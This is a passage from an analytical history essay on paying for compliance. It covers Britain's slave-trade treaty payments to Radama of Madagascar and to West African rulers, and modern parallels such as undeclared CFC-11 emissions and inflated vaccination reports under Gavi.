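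Hastie answered to the governor of Mauritius, so his countersignature was formally independent of Radama, but he had a personal stake in the treaty. He had negotiated it, and his pay had risen from 150 to 200 dollars a month when he became chief agent, a post that existed only because of the alliance. Refusing to countersign would have endangered his job and his main achievement, and it would have embarrassed Farquhar, who had assured his superiors that the island's future lay in Radama's hands. Both signatories and the governor who received the certificate therefore had reasons to want it to be true, though this does not show that Hastie signed anything false.

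The best check on Radama and Hastie was the Royal Navy, which had the right to patrol Malagasy waters under the 1820 agreement. A captain who caught a ship full of slaves from Tamatave would have had evidence that neither man controlled.

### Hall's refusal to pay

Soon after the signing, Farquhar left for London to have the treaty ratified. He ordered Hastie to return to Antananarivo and give Radama the Equivalent in articles of "the first quality". Farquhar's temporary replacement, General Gage John Hall, repudiated the alliance within a few months. Hall abolished the post of agent, recalled Hastie, and sent home the young Malagasy whom Radama had sent to Mauritius for training. Farquhar was too far away to prevent any of it.

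It is debatable whether Hall broke a treaty or declined to complete one, because the 1817 agreement was a draft awaiting ratification. The UK Parliament record dates its entry into force to 11 October 1820, almost three years after the signing. But Radama had little reason to care about the distinction, since he had already published the ban and given up his tax.

It is less clear how well Radama had enforced the ban by then. Copland writes in his chapter summary that the first proclamation was "not obeyed". Campbell blames Hall, arguing that his decision obliged Radama to resume selling slaves. Both could be right, since Radama had had only a few months to suppress a trade that had enriched most of the Merina elite. Campbell does not trace Hall's refusal to any finding that Radama had cheated, so we cannot learn from the one clear interruption in payments whether Britain would have acted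 on a false certificate.

The slave trade revived quickly. Hastie's lowest estimate was 3,000 to 4,000 people a year. Tamatave quadrupled in size between 1818 and 1820, and by then sixty European slave traders lived there. In 1819 Radama sent an army under John Brady, a former British corporal who had stayed behind after the 1816 mission, to secure his control of the trade. The army killed René's half-brother Fiche, who ruled a settlement just south of Tamatave, and massacred his men.

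Hall's decision also damaged Britain's wider position. René made an alliance with a French agent, and Radama hired a French ex-soldier named Robin, who later became the royal secretary, to teach at his court. The Spectator, reviewing a book on Madagascar in 1838, reported that "False as the English" had once been a proverb among the Merina. The magazine used the case to question whether governments should enter into such arrangements at all, since a change of policy on either side would bring them discredit.

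### The renewal of 1820

Farquhar returned to Mauritius in mid-1820 and immediately sent Hastie back to Antananarivo. Radama now also asked Britain to train his subjects, but he did not ask for more money. He said that only instruction would reconcile them to giving up the trade.

Hastie had authority to promise craftsmen and to take some trainees to Mauritius, but not to send anyone to England. Radama asked for twenty places there, and Hastie offered six. On 11 October Radama replied that he would sign that day if Britain took twenty people, ten to Mauritius and ten to England. Hastie agreed and said he would pay for the ten in England himself if he had to. The UK Parliament's *Additional Articles to the Treaty of 1817, October 23, with Madagascar* officially records the supplementary terms.

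The training may have compensated the nobles for the income they had lost from the slave trade, which the Equivalent could not do because its muskets and dollars went to the king. Radama chose the trainees from the children of the capital's richest and most respected families, who competed for the places. Copland says one man offered 3,000 dollars for his child to go, more than all the coin in a year's Equivalent. Radama bargained him down to 1,500 and then charged him nothing.

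After the king's experience with Hall, education had the added advantage that no later governor could take it back. This also meant that Britain couldn't withdraw it if the king broke the treaty, a weakness of any one-off compensation, though Britain could still threaten to stop accepting new trainees. Britain eventually trained about 100 people at home, on Mauritius and aboard naval ships.

Radama republished his proclamation and sent orders to the districts. The two governments agreed further terms at Tamatave on 31 May 1823, recorded in the UK Parliament's *Additional Articles to the Treaties of 1817, October 23, and 1820*, "for the prevention of the Slave Trade".

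### How far did exports fall?

Copland wrote that not one slave left the country after the renewal, that the European dealers withdrew, and that officials sent the slaves already waiting on the coast back inland to work on farms. But he finished his book in January 1822, only fifteen months after the renewal. He took his account of these events from missionary reports and wrote partly to win support for the London Missionary Society, which had taken charge of the trainees in England. His claim is good evidence that the ban had a visible effect at first, but it doesn't reliably show that nobody evaded it.

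The size of the fall also depends on where exports started. Campbell's 1987 article estimates that they dropped from 2,000 a year in 1800 to an average of about 500 a year from then until 1820. He thinks the British takeover of Mauritius had severely restricted the trade before Radama signed any treaty. Hastie's figure for the years after Hall's refusal is at least six times Campbell's average.

The two estimates are hard to reconcile. At Hastie's rate of 3,000 a year, 7,500 people would have been exported in the two and a half years before the renewal, three-quarters of the two-decade total implied by Campbell's average. Perhaps the trade surged after 1818 from a very low level. Hastie may also have included slaves from outside Imerina, or exaggerated, since he was arguing for the alliance that had employed him. The treaty prevented perhaps 500 exports a year if Campbell's average is the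 right baseline, and several thousand if Hastie's figure is.

Both figures are right only if the slaves did not leave by another route. Traders had changed routes before. When the east coast became insecure in the late eighteenth century, merchants from Mauritius and neighbouring Réunion tried the north-west, and then turned to East Africa when the Antalaotra charged too much. The Malagasy share of Réunion's slaves fell from 42% in 1765 to 26.4% in 1808. After 1820, a dealer shut out of Tamatave could try the same places, and Radama's certificate did not cover rulers who did not obey him.

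A dealer could also keep using the same route by calling the people he shipped apprentices or indentured workers instead of slaves. Farquhar warned Hastie, when sending him back in 1820, not to encourage proposals by private individuals on Mauritius and Réunion to take Malagasy "apprentices", which he thought would lead to a "concealed Slave traffic". The French commander at Nosy Boraha later hoped to obtain 500 young *engagés*, or indentured workers, from Radama. That plan failed, but the French colony there had 182 *engagés* in 1825. An official could count such people as free workers and certify in good faith that no slaves had left.

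The evidence suggests that exports through the ports Radama controlled fell sharply after 1820. It is much less certain that exports from the whole island fell as much.

### Why Radama gave up the payment

Campbell argues that Radama reneged on the treaty in 1825–26 because it had failed to bring the economic benefits he expected. Historians traditionally blamed the end of the alliance on his successor, Queen Ranavalona I, whom they portrayed as hostile to foreigners. Ranavalona, who took the throne when Radama died in 1828, endorsed Radama's decision, extended his policy of economic self-sufficiency, and expelled most foreigners in 1835.

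A rough calculation supports Campbell's view that Radama had made a poor bargain. In 1787 the price of a slave at one east-coast port reached 77 piastres, or Spanish dollars. At that price, 500 slaves would have sold for 38,500 dollars and 3,500 for about 270,000, while the Equivalent was worth perhaps 20,000. The comparison is crude because the price is from thirty years before the treaty and Radama shared the proceeds with nobles, merchants and coastal rulers. But the slave trade had also brought in cash that he could spend on imports, whereas the Equivalent included goods he could not use as payment, such as 400 pairs of soldiers' trousers.

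Radama had expected the British to help develop other exports to fill the gap, but little came of it. An early British envoy had brought cotton, pepper and coffee seeds to Imerina, but the crops failed. In March 1821 the Mauritius government's gazette invited British planters, traders and craftsmen to settle in Madagascar, but hardly any responded. At the end of 1822 there were about twenty British residents in Imerina, including the missionaries and their wives.

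By 1825, in Campbell's account, Radama was convinced that the government of Mauritius meant to subordinate his kingdom to British interests. His belief was well founded, since a separate treaty of February 1817 had given British subjects the right to settle in Merina territory, and Farquhar intended the governor of Mauritius to hold the real power there while Radama kept his title.

Radama left openly, so better monitoring would not have saved the agreement. His reasons for leaving are indirect evidence that he had mostly kept his promise. If he had been secretly exporting thousands of slaves a year while collecting the Equivalent, he would have lost little from the ban and had less reason to end the agreement.

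### Paying in weapons

According to a later article in Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words*, which Dickens Journals Online reproduces, the British government could not be seen to take part in a conquest, but it supplied arms and stores, and Brady drilled the troops. Radama made Brady a general and became king of Madagascar in fact as well as in name. A hundred muskets a year would have added little to an army of 30,000, so the gunpowder, training and British political support probably mattered more.

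Conquest made Radama better able to keep his promise, because each port he gained was another place where his ban could have some effect. In 1817 he was certifying that he enforced the ban, but his kingdom had no ports. In 1823 his forces, with British support, crushed an alliance of chiefs on the north-east coast who had sided with France. In 1825 they put down an uprising among the Betsimisaraka, the main people of that coast, and captured Fort Dauphin.

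Merina armies routinely took captives from the people Radama conquered, and one expedition in 1816 returned with 2,000 slaves and 4,000 cattle. Campbell notes that such wars kept the supply of slaves constant until 1820, even while exports were low. The treaty closed the overseas market for these captives, but it did not forbid anyone to take them or to put them to work in Imerina. The goods Britain paid Radama to reduce the export of slaves therefore helped him expand slavery within Madagascar.

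Weapons were a poor form of payment even if Britain cared only about exports. Radama kept every musket he received, so each delivery made him less dependent on the next. By the end of 1825 he had taken the last French post on the mainland, and France held only Nosy Boraha. He needed British gunpowder much less than he had in 1817, so the threat of losing it had weakened.

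## What became of Britain's other payments for ending the slave trade?

Britain also tried to buy an end to the slave trade elsewhere, in three main ways. It gave lump sums to Portugal and Spain under treaties of 1815 and 1817. In 1841 it offered rulers on the River Niger a share of future trade with British merchants. From about 1840 its naval officers promised yearly presents or stipends to rulers on the West African coast. Unlike Radama, the recipients did not have to sign a regular certificate of compliance, so British officers had to find out for themselves whether slave exports had stopped.

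### Lump sums to Portugal and Spain

Britain and Portugal signed two agreements at the Congress of Vienna in January 1815. In one, Britain promised £300,000 to settle claims for Portuguese ships that the Royal Navy had seized. In the other, Portugal banned its subjects from slave trading north of the equator, and Britain cancelled what remained of a £600,000 loan from 1809. Spain signed a treaty on 23 September 1817, a month before Radama signed his. It received £400,000, due the following February, and promised to end slave trading north of the equator immediately and everywhere else from May 1820.

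Spain's payment was due more than two years before its full ban began, so Britain had nothing left to withhold if Spain ignored the ban. Cuba, a Spanish colony, took in around half a million more enslaved Africans after 1820. The money was supposed to compensate Spanish subjects for their losses, but King Ferdinand VII put it towards warships from Russia, so the merchants and planters who had to give up the trade had little reason to cooperate.

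Portugal's ban left the southern trade to Brazil legal. Brazil became independent in 1822, took over the Portuguese treaties in 1826, and outlawed slave imports in 1831, but it enforced that law only briefly. Imports stayed high through the 1840s. Britain had to negotiate a new treaty with Spain in 1835. Parliament authorised the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships in 1839, and Britain had to negotiate a new treaty with Portugal in 1842.

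The 1817 treaties with Spain and Portugal allowed British warships to search those countries' merchant ships, and set up courts, with judges from both sides, to rule on the ships they seized. But the rules had large gaps. Unseen Histories' *The Royal Navy's Campaign to Suppress the Slave Trade with Stephen Taylor* describes how a captain loading in port could escape capture by quickly sending his captives ashore. Ships leaving the Bights of Benin and Biafra, where the navy concentrated its patrols, had to sail only about 250 miles to cross the equator, beyond which the navy could not capture them.

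In 1826 the court at Freetown, in Sierra Leone, heard the cases of two Brazilian ships, the *Activo* and the *Perpetuo Defensor*. Both had loaded captives north of the equator, which was illegal, but the navy had caught them south of it. Although nobody seriously doubted where the captives had come from, the court returned the ships to their owners and awarded damages against Britain, subject to the two governments' approval.

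A much larger lump sum worked better inside the British Empire. Under the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833, the government paid slaveowners £20 million, about 5% of GDP, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). It could pay them once because colonial courts could enforce the new law without relying on their goodwill. Britain had no authority to make or enforce laws in Cuba or Brazil.

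### A share of the Niger trade

The British government sent three steamers to the Niger in 1841 to make treaties with rulers in the interior. William Allen commanded one of the steamers and was one of the four commissioners who negotiated. His *Narrative of the Expedition to the River Niger* reprints the commissioners' instructions from Lord John Russell, the colonial secretary. They could offer a ruler who abolished the slave trade up to one twentieth of the value of British goods sold in his territory. They were also to argue that he would no longer need to fight wars for captives, and that his subjects would be worth more to him as farmers and traders than sold as slaves.

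Obi Osai, the ruler of Aboh in the Niger Delta, signed a treaty on 28 August. The terms recorded in *William Allen's Narrative of the 1841 Niger expedition* were less generous than the offer sounded. Obi could charge duties of at most one twentieth on British goods, he could not tax exports, and British boats could use the river without paying tolls. If he already collected such duties, he may have been giving up revenue. His only certain gain was the presents he received at the signing, including a double-barrelled gun, a telescope, 32 small looking-glasses, a sergeant-major's uniform, an oil press and an Arabic Bible.

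If Obi broke the treaty, he would lose the duties and incur the Queen's "severe displeasure". But the duties would come from merchants, so the British government could stop them only by keeping the merchants away. Suppose the merchants sold £10,000 of goods a year at Aboh and made a 10% profit. A boycott would cost Obi at most £500 a year in duties and the merchants £1,000 in profit. Stopping a cash payment would have saved the government money, but this penalty would have fallen heavily on British traders.

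The treaty allowed Britain to station an agent at Aboh to check compliance. Russell's instructions let the commissioners promise the agent an allowance for only one year. The commissioners could also appoint a British merchant, whose reward would be the extra protection that came with the title. A merchant who reported a breach would have been asking his government to cut off his own customers.

The scheme was never properly tested. In his *Report of Proceedings*, Allen recalled that Obi had agreed to everything so readily that the commissioners wondered if he was sincere, although his requests for further explanation suggested that he was. The Attah, the king at Iddah further upriver, agreed to a similar treaty in early September. By 18 September fever had killed eight men, and two of the three steamers soon headed back to sea. The third followed in great distress, and the government decided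 not to send white crews up the river again. Without regular British trade, Obi's twentieth was worth almost nothing to him, whether or not he complied.

Both treaties needed the Queen's approval. The Admiralty included them in a list of agreements it sent to naval officers in June 1844, which suggests that London had accepted them. But the list also included Radama's treaty, which had collapsed in the 1820s, so the list is poor evidence that anyone was still complying or paying.

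### Yearly payments on the coast

Coastal rulers received simpler offers. In May 1841 Kings Bell and Acqua, on the Cameroons River, agreed to end slave exports in return for yearly deliveries of goods such as muskets, cloth and rum. In December Eyo and Eyamba, who ruled the main towns of Old Calabar, made a similar promise in return for 2,000 dollars a year for five years. The Admiralty's list contains all four agreements.

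It does not contain one with Bonny, the leading palm-oil port in the Niger Delta. In 1841 King Pepple of Bonny had obtained a promise of 10,000 dollars a year for five years, much more than an 1839 agreement had offered. A British officer had signed the 1841 agreement, but London refused to ratify it, much as General Hall had refused to pay Radama.

Slave exports from Bonny dwindled in the 1840s anyway, as its merchants turned to palm oil, though some of the slave trade moved to nearby Brass. This is the closest thing on the coast to a test of whether the payments were necessary, though an imperfect one, because Pepple still hoped to be paid and the navy was watching his port. It suggests that a fall in slave exports at Old Calabar, where palm oil was also replacing slaves, would have been weak evidence that paying 2,000 dollars a year had worked.

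The five-year limit weakened the stipends further. In the cod example, an island that knows its final payment date cheats for the last nine years. Suppose a ruler at Old Calabar had the same patience as the island and the same one-in-ten chance of losing the money after a breach. In the first year he had four more payments of 2,000 dollars to lose, so a breach would cost him at most about 620 dollars on average, after discounting the later payments. If he could make more than that from a year of slave exports, the stipend would not have deterred him even in the first year, and by the fifth he had no further payments to lose.

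### What naval officers could see

The Admiralty's instructions of June 1844 set out how officers should deal with African rulers. Before opening talks, an officer had to find out who sold slaves in the area, where the captives came from, how buyers paid, and whether the chief had the power to stop them. He could not use threats. If the chief refused to sign, the officer was supposed to leave on good enough terms for someone to try again.

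The instructions also dealt with the problem that Pepple had run into. An officer who kept exactly to the standard text could declare the Queen's approval on the spot, but he had to consult London before adding anything. This made the signature more trustworthy, but it also made it much harder for a chief to negotiate a better price, as Pepple had done.

After the signing, officers had to watch the chief closely until they trusted him. The senior officer then had to visit him, or send a ship's commander, at least once every six months. A visitor could look for shackles and barracoons, the buildings where dealers held captives until a ship arrived. He could not treat the presence of slaves as a breach, because Britain claimed no right to interfere with slavery inside Africa. Hastie had faced the same difficulty in Antananarivo.

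Two visits a year would have caught very few shipments. If each lasted three days and came at random, the chance that an officer was present on the day a particular ship loaded would be less than 2%. In the cod example, no payment the mainland could afford would have kept the island honest with so low a chance of being caught. A chief's risk was higher if he sold many shiploads or if his buyers had to get past a patrol, but lower if he heard that a warship was coming.

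Rulers could also restrict what outsiders saw. In 1836 a British traveller reported that the Temne, who lived inland from Freetown, had forbidden strangers to go further east than the town of Magbelly, on pain of death. In *West African Resistance and the Formation of British Abolitionist International Law (1840-1880)*, the legal historian Inge Van Hulle describes rulers who pressed for favourable clauses before signing treaties, which they then undermined by evasion or force. Such behaviour was rational when the reward was modest and the inspectors were far away.

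The best evidence often came from people whom dealers had tried to sell. In December 1844 Tom Peters, William Mering and John Sharp testified before a magistrate in Freetown. The navy had freed all three from slave ships once before. They later went to work outside the colony, where local people seized them and a Spanish dealer called Louis bought them. He put them aboard the *Engañador* with 345 other captives, but a British ship captured the slave ship.

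Their testimony identified the dealer and helped the colony's lieutenant-governor, William Fergusson, work out that Louis operated in the territory of a chief named Harry Tucker. An officer visiting every six months would probably not have learned this much. Fergusson demanded an explanation and redress. On 20 January 1845, a month after the men testified, he judged Tucker's answer inadequate and authorised the navy to use force.

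### Burned depots, Lagos and Epe

The Admiralty's ban on threats applied only to the negotiations. If a chief who signed was still exporting slaves, the officer had to demand that he hand over the captives waiting for shipment and destroy the barracoons. The officer could use force if necessary to enforce those demands, but otherwise only at the chief's written request or where a treaty gave Britain the right.

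Russell's instructions for the Niger contained a similar tension. The commissioners were not allowed to suggest that refusal would lead to an attack on a ruler's territory. But if he did refuse, they had to tell him that the navy would try to stop his exports, and that he and his subjects would "when perhaps too late, see cause to regret their conduct". A ruler would almost certainly have heard that as a threat.

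Naval officers had begun burning slave depots, known as barracoons, before the 1844 instructions. Joseph Denman destroyed the barracoons at Gallinas, south of Freetown, in 1840. According to a timeline in Sullivan's *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, the campaign suffered a setback when a letter by Lord Aberdeen, the foreign secretary, accidentally became public and raised doubts about whether the attack was legal. A slave trader named Burón sued Denman for damages, but the court found for Denman in 1848. Commodore Hotham also took action against the Gallinas barracoons in 1849, so Denman's attack had evidently not ended the trade there.

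Britain's largest use of force was at Lagos. In December 1851 British warships attacked the town, drove out its king, Kosoko, and installed his rival Akitoye, who had promised to end the slave trade. Akitoye signed a treaty on a British ship on 1 January 1852. The treaty offered him no stipend. If slave exports resumed, Britain could suppress them by force on his territory, and its officers could destroy any slave traders' buildings that he failed to destroy himself.

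Kosoko fled to Epe, on the lagoon east of Lagos, and gathered about 400 warriors. He attacked Lagos twice in August 1853. In the second attack his men came close to the palace before naval gunfire drove them back. On 28 September 1854 he reached an agreement with the British consul, Benjamin Campbell. Kosoko promised to make no attempt to retake Lagos, to give up slave exports, and to keep slave traders out of his territory. In return, he received:

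- recognition of Palma as his port for lawful trade
- an export duty there of one head of cowries, the shells that people used as money, on each 120-gallon cask of palm oil, plus a smaller duty on ivory
- a yearly allowance for life of 2,000 heads of cowries or 1,000 dollars, whichever he preferred, for "due and faithful performance" of the agreement

Kosoko's allowance was better designed than the five-year stipends. Nobody knew when he would die, so there was no known final year in which he could safely cheat. The consul at Lagos was close enough to hear about a breach. The duty gave Kosoko a growing income from lawful exports, and at 2,000 casks of oil a year it would have equalled the allowance. The main weakness was that the British government could annul the agreement, so Kosoko had to trust Britain to keep paying. The agreement took effect on the day of signing, without waiting for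 London to ratify it, but its text doesn't show how regularly Britain paid.

Even if Kosoko kept every promise, the allowance might have had little to do with it. A British attack had driven him from his throne less than three years earlier, and he knew he could lose Epe the same way. The agreement also gave him a recognised port, which may have been worth more to him than 1,000 dollars. The same allowance also paid for his promise to leave Lagos alone, so Britain might have gone on paying it to keep the peace even if some slaves had been smuggled out through Palma.

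The effect of the payments is also hard to isolate for most of the coastal treaties, because patrols and raids on depots changed and the palm-oil trade grew in the same years, often in the same ports. A historian would need to find rulers who received a stipend without facing warships, and there were hardly any.

### Patrols and demand for slaves

The evidence that warships were decisive, like the evidence for stipends, is weaker than one might expect. *The Long Campaign* (2025), by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, uses new archival data to trace how the navy's patrols expanded and how well they worked. It also compares enforcement at sea with changes in demand for slaves in the Americas, and examines votes on proposals to end the patrols.

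At their peak in the late 1840s and early 1850s, the patrols took up more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet. Over the whole campaign, they captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. But according to Marginal Revolution's summary of the findings, they reduced the trade modestly at best. The large fall came after Brazil passed a law against slave imports in 1850. Ships under Brazilian or Portuguese flags had by then accounted for nearly 80% of transatlantic slave voyages.

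Capture alone could not end the trade, because the navy intercepted only a small share of it. Slave ships carried an estimated 3.2 million people from Africa between 1808 and 1863. The navy freed perhaps 150,000 of them, or nearly 200,000 by some estimates, which is roughly 5% or 6%. These figures leave out voyages that dealers abandoned because of the patrols, and they average over decades in which the treaties allowed much of the trade. Still, a merchant who expected to lose one cargo in twenty could cover the loss by charging a little more for the other nineteen.

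Patrols and demand were not entirely separate, because Britain also used its navy to change Brazilian policy. Parliament authorised the seizure of Brazilian slave ships in 1845, and in 1850, as Sullivan notes, a British squadron began seizing them in Brazil's own waters. Brazil then enforced a new law, which was the decisive change, and it was receiving no payment for doing so. The navy may therefore have done more by putting pressure on one large buyer than by chasing ships off the African coast.

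This suggests that the stipends played a minor part, but they were also very cheap. Kosoko's 1,000 dollars a year was trivial compared with the cost of keeping a seventh of the fleet on patrol, so a stipend was worth paying if it prevented even a few shipments.

### Bargains between equals or steps towards colonial rule?

Some historians regard Britain's treaties and joint courts as forerunners of international human rights law, while others see the whole campaign as cultural imperialism. Marginal Revolution, drawing on Gwee and Tan's study of the votes, emphasises the moral conviction that kept Britain paying for patrols that brought it no direct economic benefit. That may be a fair account of British motives, but sincere abolitionists could still impose unequal treaties.

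Van Hulle argues that African rulers and British officials continually negotiated the rules as their relative power shifted, rather than Britain simply designing and imposing them. Pepple's larger stipend and Kosoko's port both fit this account. But in *Vernacular International Law in West Africa* she also argues that slave-trade treaties, cessions of land and the use of force were closely linked and together helped create European dominance. Britain might gain strategic territory through a treaty to suppress the slave trade and later use the same treaty to justify an attack.

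The treaties of the 1840s and 1850s also support that second argument. At Iddah, the Attah agreed to cede land for a model farm in the same treaty that banned the slave trade. At Aboh, Britain wrote the terms and reserved the right to change them, including the payment, after Obi had signed. A British officer would decide whether an Aboh boat had carried slaves, while Obi or his headman could only watch.

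The balance of power differed from place to place and usually shifted in Britain's favour. Pepple could hold out for more money because Britain wanted his cooperation and his palm oil. Kosoko negotiated as an exile, though he got good terms for someone in that position. He promised not to reclaim his kingdom, Lagos, and Britain annexed it seven years after the agreement.

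## What happened when modern programmes relied on self-reported compliance?

Some modern programmes left better records than Britain's payments to rulers in West Africa and Madagascar, because outsiders measured the same thing that a government or company had reported. Nobody counted slave exports well enough to say how often those rulers broke their promises. Four modern cases are especially informative: the treaty that protects the ozone layer, a scheme that paid governments to immunise children, a deal that gave North Korea fuel oil for freezing its reactors, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

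### The Montreal Protocol and the missing CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires each member government to report every year how much of each ozone-destroying chemical it produces, imports and exports. Richer members pay into a Multilateral Fund that helps poorer ones stop using these chemicals. The Fund releases large grants in instalments, on condition that the recipient has stayed within its agreed limits, and it can reduce a grant for each tonne consumed above those limits.

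Reducing the payment for each tonne over the limit is a sensible penalty, because a country that has already exceeded its limit still has a reason to keep the excess small. But someone has to count the tonnes, and a count based on official records and declared factories misses undeclared ones.

One of the chemicals was CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, and the treaty required all production to end by 2010. Old foam leaks the gas for decades, so scientists expected some emissions to continue but shrink over time.

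CFC-11 is unusually easy for outsiders to check because it lasts for decades in the air and spreads around the world. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, assumed an average lifetime of 57.5 years, which means the concentration would fall by about 1.7% a year if emissions stopped. Emissions slowed the fall to 0.85% a year between 2002 and 2012. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 it was only about 0.4% a year, so more of the gas must have been entering the air, or less of it breaking down. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, Montzka and colleagues estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, from 54,000 to 67,000.

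The same measurements gave some idea of where the CFC-11 was coming from. Its concentration is slightly higher in the northern hemisphere, where most emissions occur, and this difference had grown by 50%. The Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii receives air from Eurasia in autumn. After 2012, its samples with high levels of CFC-11 also began to contain high levels of other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large quantities.

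Montzka and colleagues thought unreported new production of CFC-11 was more likely than any of the innocent explanations they considered for the apparent increase in emissions. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for at most half of the increase. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11 from foam, but the leak rate from old products would have had to double over fifteen years, which seemed improbable. Factories can also make CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, but probably not enough to explain the increase.

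This was strong evidence that someone was breaking the rules, but the Fund could not have used it to decide whose grant to cut. Matt Rigby, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Bristol, told the science magazine Eos that the signal becomes more diffuse further from the source. He and his colleagues therefore used stations in South Korea and Japan, and models that traced the gas backwards through the atmosphere. In 2019 they reported that eastern China had been emitting an extra 7,000 tonnes a year since around 2013, mostly from in or near the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

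Eastern China accounts for a little over half of the 13,000-tonne global increase in emissions. If atmospheric circulation made the global estimate too high, eastern China's share could be much larger, perhaps nearly all of the increase. But the networks that detect regional emissions have gaps and could have missed other sources (The Conversation, 2019).

Even the regional measurements could not show which industry was responsible or what officials knew. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the New York Times had separately reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11. If the factories were also hiding their production from the government, it could have filed a false yearly report without knowing it. The island captain who fishes against orders creates the same problem.

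Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal production plants. Between 2018 and 2019, global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes to 52,000, roughly their level before the rise. The damage to the ozone layer will probably be small if emissions stay down, but some of the illegal gas has yet to escape. The stock of CFC-11 in foam and other products had grown by between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes by the beginning of 2020.

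It is hard to credit conditional payments with this recovery. The grants for stopping CFC production had mostly ended by the time the violation began, which is when we would expect cheating based on the cod example. The Fund was still paying China to phase out the chemicals that had replaced CFCs, so it had money to withhold. But the factories that profited from CFC-11 were not necessarily the ones receiving grants, and emissions fell after both worldwide publicity and a domestic crackdown.

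### Gavi's payments for immunised children

Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, started a scheme called Immunisation Services Support in 2000. It paid governments $20 for each child above an agreed baseline who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP3). Governments could decide how to spend the money, according to D+C's *Performance-based aid*.

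Health ministries supplied the numbers from the records of clinics and other providers. Gavi has said that its board chose this method because it needed timely data and wanted to strengthen governments' own record-keeping rather than build a parallel system. The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, reviewed each country's figures before they went to the committee that recommended rewards.

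In the cod example, the mainland's payment does not change what the spring catch is worth, so a larger payment makes cheating less attractive. Under Gavi's scheme, however, the payment was also the gain from cheating. A ministry received the same $20 for a nonexistent child as for a real one, and the nonexistent child cost nothing to vaccinate. Doubling the rate would have doubled the reward for exaggerating as well as the reward for immunising.

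*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (2008), by Stephen Lim, Christopher Murray and colleagues, compared the official reports with household surveys, in which interviewers ask families about their children's vaccinations. Up to 2006, the 51 countries receiving payments had reported immunising 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys implied 7.4 million, with an uncertainty range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. Gavi had paid $290 million. At $20 a child, the survey figure justified only about $150 million.

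Exaggeration was common, though its size varied widely. Of the 51 countries, 39 overstated their increase in immunization coverage, six of them by a factor of four and another ten by more than a factor of two, according to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008). Eight countries understated their increase. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was close to 100%, while survey estimates were nearer to 50%.

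Surveys can also be wrong. Parents may forget a dose, and WHO objected that Lim and colleagues had used data from some countries to fill gaps in others. The Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring* (2008) argued that the truth usually lies between the survey estimates and the official counts. Surveys may miss some vaccinated children, while health workers may record injections they did not give or count the same child twice, so official counts can be too high even if ministers report them honestly.

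In 1999, worldwide coverage was already 81% in official reports, compared with 69% in surveys. By 2006 the figures were 90% and 74%, so the gap had grown from 12 percentage points to 16. Official figures had also differed substantially from surveys during a UN immunisation campaign that began in the 1980s, which suggests that public targets can inflate reports even without a payment for each child.

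The change in the gap is therefore better evidence against the payments. Lim and colleagues found that the gap widened when a country joined Gavi's scheme, even after allowing for permanent differences between countries and for trends that affected all of them. Justin Sandefur and Amanda Glassman later found a similar effect in 41 African countries, where the scheme led governments to overstate coverage by about 5%, according to the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*. They also found that after African governments abolished school fees and began funding schools by the number of pupils, the gap between official enrolment figures and surveys grew by roughly 10 percentage points.

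However, later comparisons found that official DTP3 figures were no more inflated than those for other vaccines, even in countries eligible for Gavi's money. If ministries had been exaggerating only the number that earned them $20, the DTP3 figures should have been more inflated than the rest. But a clinic that invents a visit may record several vaccines at once, so payment for one could inflate the figures for all of them. On balance, the payments probably made reporting worse, but they weren't the only cause of the gap.

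An evaluation that Gavi commissioned in 2007 had already recognised that some countries might be misreporting, and Gavi had then ordered a further study of data quality. It had also audited countries' reporting systems. *Performance Based Reward for Immunization* (Trap, Trap and colleagues, 2011) compared repeated audits in nine countries and found that reporting quality had improved. Reporting can improve by this measure without the records becoming more accurate, however, because an auditor who follows the paperwork from the capital back to a clinic still has to trust what the nurse wrote.

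In December 2008 Gavi suspended the payments to every country while experts reviewed the data. This was a little like a price war in Green and Porter's cartel, because countries that had reported honestly also lost money, though only for about three months.

Gavi then did its own recount with WHO, which it described in an early 2009 update. The recount identified only eight countries that might have been overpaid, by a total of $30 million to $40 million, and three that had been slightly underpaid. One country accounted for about $33 million of the possible overpayment, and Gavi had paid only half of that. Gavi complained that Lim and colleagues had mixed initial grants with later rewards, included two countries that never received a reward, and ignored uncertainty in their models.

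Some of those objections are reasonable, but the recount was not a very independent test. Gavi compared ministries' reports with WHO and UNICEF estimates, which drew partly on ministries' reports, so an exaggeration in both would not have shown up as a difference. Lim and colleagues had also published an uncertainty range for the justified payments, and even its upper end, $184 million, was more than $100 million below the $290 million Gavi had paid. Gavi described its lower estimate as just over 1% of everything it had ever disbursed, but it was 10% to 14% of the $290 million.

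The experts recommended keeping the scheme but calculating rewards from the WHO and UNICEF estimates. In March 2009 Gavi lifted the suspension for all but seven countries. Development Today's *GAVI unfreezes payments. Key criticism remains unanswered* (2009) reported that the researchers behind the study said their main finding remained unaddressed.

According to Gavi's *Country programme update 2009* (2010), six of the twelve countries with the most worrying discrepancies were eligible for rewards again by late 2010, including Pakistan and Bangladesh. The other six were the Central African Republic, Chad, Guinea, Indonesia, Mali and Nigeria. Gavi proposed to include all of these except Indonesia in a new incentive programme for countries with low coverage. A health charity cannot easily make a credible threat to stop paying, because unvaccinated children would suffer most.

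Gavi also found no misuse of funds, and its board accepted that Gavi had made the payments according to the scheme's rules. This left little basis for reclaiming the money. Under those rules, Gavi paid $20 for each child reported, so a country that reported in good faith from bad records had not obviously broken them.

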